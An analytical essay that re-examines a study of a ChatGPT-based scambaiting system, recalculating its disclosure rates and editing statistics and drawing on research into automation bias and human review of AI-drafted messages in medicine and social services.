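A company ran the system for about five months. The company collected scammers' addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting platforms, and wrote to 2,638 of them in the name of ten fake victims. When a scammer answered, ChatGPT drafted the next reply. For 120 days, operators checked the drafts for safety and sent them unedited. For 34 days, they could also edit the drafts. The two sides exchanged 18,797 messages, and 466 scammers disclosed a bank account.

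| | Unedited, 120 days | Open to editing, 34 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers approached | 1,865 | 773 |
| Disclosures (calculated from the rates) | 332 | 134 |
| Disclosure rate, all approaches | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Scammers who answered | 891 | 394 |
| Disclosure rate among those who answered, as published | 30.9% | 34.0% |
| The same rate, recalculated | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| Average turns to disclosure | 10.8 | 9.1 |
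| Average days to disclosure | 8.9 | 3.8 |

Across all approaches, the unedited period did half a percentage point better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of editing runs from about 3.7 points worse to 2.7 points better.

It is reasonable to count only the scammers who answered, because operators couldn't edit the opening message and so couldn't affect whether anyone replied to it. About half of the addresses that never replied were also already inactive. Among the scammers who answered, Siadati and colleagues report 30.9% for the unedited period and 34.0% for the period with editing, which looks like a modest human advantage.

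But 332 disclosures are 30.9% of 1,074 conversations, and the paper's table lists only 891 answered conversations for the unedited period. The larger number seems to come from a sentence in the paper that gives 1,170 as the number of scammers who never answered, which leaves 1,468 who did. The table has 1,285, and the whole difference of 183 falls in the unedited period. With 891 conversations, the unedited rate rises to 37.3%, which is higher than the edited rate.

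The figure of 891 is probably right, since it matches the 47.8% answer rate that the paper gives more than once. The choice doesn't matter much, because both versions leave a gap of about three points, in opposite directions, and a gap that large would occur about one time in four even if editing had no effect.

Other counts in the paper are also inconsistent. The analysis of conversation length has 509 successful conversations instead of 466, and the analysis of scammers' silences has only 33. Siadati and colleagues may have used different definitions or subsets, but they don't explain the differences.

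Even with perfect counts, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of editing. The company didn't assign scammers to the two periods at random, and it kept changing its prompts throughout. It also approached more scammers per day in the editing period, about 23 compared with 16. People checked the messages in both periods, so the unedited period can't show how the agent would perform without those checks.

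The study was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. With this many approaches, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 percentage points. It would probably have missed a worthwhile benefit from editing, such as a rise in the disclosure rate from 18% to 21%.

### Whether editing made scammers disclose sooner

The difference in speed looks much more impressive. With editing, disclosures took 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, and slightly fewer turns. Siadati and colleagues suggest that the system was more aggressive or adaptive when operators could edit.

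The typical disclosure, however, was hardly any faster. The median was 3.2 days in the editing period and 3.3 days overall, so the median for the unedited period can't have been much higher. Nearly all of the gap comes from the slowest cases. In the editing period, 90% of disclosures arrived within 7.5 days, compared with 25.3 days in the unedited period.

A shorter period can produce this pattern by itself. If a conversation began on day 30 and the records stopped on day 34, only a disclosure within four days would count. Slower disclosures would go unrecorded, so the average recorded time to disclosure would fall.

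To estimate the size of this effect, I fitted a standard skewed curve (a lognormal) to the disclosure times in the unedited period. I then assumed that editing did nothing, that the company approached scammers at a steady rate, and that it stopped recording when the 34 days were over. Under these assumptions, the average falls from 8.9 days to about 4, close to the reported 3.8. The median matches less well, at about 2.4 days instead of 3.2.

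On the same assumptions, a cut-off would also have hidden about a fifth of the editing period's disclosures, compared with 7% of the unedited period's. Correcting for this gives disclosure rates of about 22% with editing and 19% without. That difference could still be due to chance, but a cut-off would make editing look faster and less successful than it was.

It's unclear whether the records stopped after 34 days. One scammer in the editing period wrote back after 126.8 days of silence, and about 7% of the conversations had a silence of more than 30 days. The company must have followed some conversations for longer, or counted some that had started earlier. But the longest silence in each conversation in this period averaged 6.8 days, while the average conversation lasted 5.2 days, which is impossible if both figures cover the same conversations. Perhaps the researchers applied the cut-off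 to only one of the figures.

The company's records could settle this. The researchers could include only conversations that began at least two weeks before the end of each period, and count the disclosures made in the first two weeks of each conversation. This would give every conversation in both periods the same amount of time.

### How much the operators changed

Editing can only help if operators change something that matters. Siadati and colleagues report that operators sent 69% of drafts unchanged (1,905 of 2,760). This is their main figure for the quality of the agent's writing, but other results in the paper contradict it.

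The paper also reports that operators changed up to 5 characters in 35.5% of drafts, 6 to 20 in 10.1%, 21 to 50 in 2.1%, and more than 50 in 10.5%. These add up to 58.2%, which leaves only about 42% unchanged. The acceptance rate was 51.5% in successful conversations and 33.2% in unsuccessful ones, so no weighted average of the two can reach 69%. But the paper also gives a median edit of zero characters, which requires at least half of the drafts to be unchanged.

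A looser definition of "unchanged" might explain some of this. If edits of up to five characters didn't count, the acceptance rate would be about 77%, so ignoring only the most trivial edits, such as an extra space, could produce 69%. The true figure is probably between 42% and 69%.

By either figure, most edits were small. Operators changed more than 20 characters in only about one draft in eight. The comparison between the two periods therefore mainly tests light copy-editing and can't show what happens when a person takes over and writes everything.

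Length seems to have mattered a lot to the operators. They accepted 73% of drafts between 51 and 200 characters but only 2% of those over 500. They also accepted almost no drafts of 50 characters or fewer, which is surprising because real people often send short replies. The published results include no explanation for this.

Siadati and colleagues suggest that acceptance could be a sign that a conversation is going well. This is plausible, but it is little evidence of whether editing helps. Operators may edit more because a scammer has become difficult, so edits could accompany failure without causing it. Edits of more than 50 characters, however, were more common in successful conversations.

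#### Acceptance in medicine

Doctors and nurses are much less willing to use AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies of AI-written replies to patients. In trials with real patient messages, clinicians used no more than about 20% of the drafts on average. In one trial, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of 19.4% among 75 health professionals in New York, although the system also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered.

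These rates aren't directly comparable with the 69%. Clinicians could ignore the draft and start with a blank page, and many studies count a draft as used if the clinician began with it. Clinicians also have more reason to be strict. In one study Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death. A reply from a fake victim only has to be plausible, so a scambaiter can reasonably accept many drafts they would have worded differently.

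High acceptance could mean that the drafts are good or that the operators aren't reading them closely. To tell these apart, somebody has to know which drafts are bad.

### Errors that reviewers let through

Experimenters can test whether human intervention improves the outcome by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Much of this research is about automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

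*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. The 27 participants rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

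Whether human intervention helps depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors.

| Planted error | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% | 18% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | 77% | 23% |
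| Number that broke the task's rules | 31% | 69% |

The rules stayed on the screen, but participants had to understand them to see the problem. A draft that contradicts something the persona wrote two weeks ago is probably more like this kind of error, because nothing in the sentence itself looks wrong. A draft that identifies its writer as an AI is more like a mistyped number.

Wrong suggestions from a chatbot can also make people do worse than they would alone. In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers answered multiple-choice questions about American food benefits. On the easy questions, those without a chatbot were right 75% of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion were right only about 30% of the time. Only four of the questions analysed were easy, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy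 on the harder ones.

The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They also rejected good advice, getting about a third of the hard questions wrong even when the chatbot was always right. A scambaiting reviewer with the same problem would let bad drafts through and rewrite good ones, which lowers r and raises h.

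#### Replies and notes written by doctors

Some medical studies look at errors that the model made by itself, which is more realistic but makes it harder to count what people missed. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons answer 144 questions from cataract patients. In one condition, the surgeons edited GPT-4o's drafts, and they left 76% of them unchanged. One surgeon would have told the patient to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he approved the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

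A scambaiter may approve slightly artificial replies for the same reason, and the suspicion they cause can add up.

The surgeons edited the drafts only lightly, but other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate and complete than answers written from scratch. They marked 7 of the edited answers as harmful, compared with 14 of those written from scratch. Accepting most of a good model's drafts may therefore be sensible, even if a few errors get through.

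Reviewers catch many serious mistakes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. All but the least experienced of the six doctors removed this from their notes. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements.

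Errors that remain after human editing can leave the result worse than human writing. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries by doctors and by a model, after other doctors had edited both. Raters found the model's edited summaries about as good overall as the doctors', but found slightly more invented content in the model's.

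### Why people accept bad drafts

Checking a draft takes effort, and fluent writing gives the reader little reason to check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people overlook signs of an error or assume the system's judgment is better than their own. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more verified less. Some may have skipped only the passages they knew to be safe.

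Beck and colleagues found that people also avoid extra work. When participants had to type the correct number after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct numbers, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A reviewer is in the same position if approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it means writing a replacement. A button that requests a new draft would make rejecting almost as easy as approving.

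People who know the relevant facts may still send AI-suggested replies that don't fit them. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), participants answered emails according to a briefing that the AI couldn't see. When they relied on its suggestions without giving it any instructions, their replies followed the briefing only 50% of the time. The researchers point out that a poor email had no consequences in the study. A scambaiter has more at stake, but might still accept a cheerful reply from a persona who is supposed to be grieving.

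*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. The radiologists are a clear exception, but experienced scambaiters who care about the result would probably do better than the online workers.

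More than a quarter of the suggestions were wrong in the main part of the mammogram experiment, and four of the last seven were wrong in Beck and colleagues' study. Bad drafts would be far rarer in scambaiting under message approval, so reviewers might catch a smaller share of them than these participants did. The results probably apply better to selective escalation, where a larger share of the drafts people see are bad.

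The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers fix 80% of the bad replies they see, which is realistic for obvious mistakes. If they fix only 30%, the threshold for holding a draft rises from about 4% to 11%, and message approval would let through 14 of the 20 bad replies instead of 4.

Choosing the right reviewers may help more than paying them for accuracy. In Beck and colleagues' study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. But the bonus was only 75 pence, and only the top tenth could get it. An operator could also measure r directly by slipping a few known bad drafts into the queue and making sure none are sent. This would show which errors each reviewer tends to miss.

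### When the handover itself arouses suspicion

A full handover creates problems that approving drafts doesn't. The person may answer more slowly than the agent, write in a different style, or not know what the agent has already told the scammer. Siadati and colleagues, Spokoyny and colleagues, and Pitumpe and Rahmati describe systems in which people stepped in, but none report whether scammers became more suspicious afterwards, so the evidence on handovers is indirect.

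Delay is probably the smallest problem, at least by email. Siadati and colleagues compared the fake victim's reply time with the scammer's next reply time across 10,225 pairs of messages. The correlation was only 0.083, so the victim's speed explained less than 1% of the variation in the scammer's. But a pair exists only if the scammer replied, so the figure excludes scammers who quit because of a delay. It also doesn't cover chat, where a sudden delay is much more noticeable.

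A change of style is harder to hide. In Sharma and colleagues' study, surgeons' answers averaged 90 characters when they wrote from scratch and 335 when they edited drafts. If a surgeon had taken over from the model halfway through a conversation, the messages would have become just over a quarter as long. The change should be smaller in practice, because the surgeons weren't trying to imitate the model and a scambaiting agent writes much shorter messages.

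Partial edits can leave traces too. Nine of the answers that surgeons had produced by editing drafts directly contained informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes. One surgeon complained that any sentence he added had to match the grammar of the AI's text. A patient wouldn't care about one clumsy sentence, and a scammer might find it reassuring, since real victims make mistakes. But a sudden mix of polished and careless writing could look like two people sharing an account.

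The person taking over also needs to know what has already been said. In the deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed, an average answered conversation had about 13 messages, or roughly 900 words, which takes around four minutes to read. The longest had 206 messages and would take nearly an hour. Someone who skims the conversation could easily ask a question that the scammer has already answered. A list of everything the agent has claimed about the persona would help, if the software updated it after each message.

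#### Letting the agent keep writing

An operator can avoid much of this by having the person decide what to say and the agent write it. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of this in which surgeons gave the model instructions such as "remove the first sentence" instead of editing the text themselves. The style mistakes disappeared, and the surgeons found this approach less demanding.

Answers that needed changes also took longer with instructions, averaging 85 seconds compared with 50 for direct editing. In five cases the model didn't follow the surgeon's instructions exactly, for example by deleting the wrong sentence, so the person has to read the new draft as well. For a scambaiter, keeping the same voice is worth the extra 35 seconds, except on the phone.

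Keeping the agent's style doesn't help if that style is what made the scammer suspicious. A person who writes like a real victim may then do better than an agent that keeps its style, even if the scammer notices the change. The persona could explain the change by saying they had switched from a computer to a phone.

An operator could test whether human intervention improves the outcome by randomly assigning flagged conversations to three groups. The agent would continue alone in the first group, follow a person's instructions in the second, and hand over completely in the third. If 37% of the scammers in one group disclosed an account and 47% did in another, about 380 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in Siadati and colleagues' study had 1,285 answered conversations in five months, so a large operator could run such a test within a year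 if enough of its conversations were flagged.
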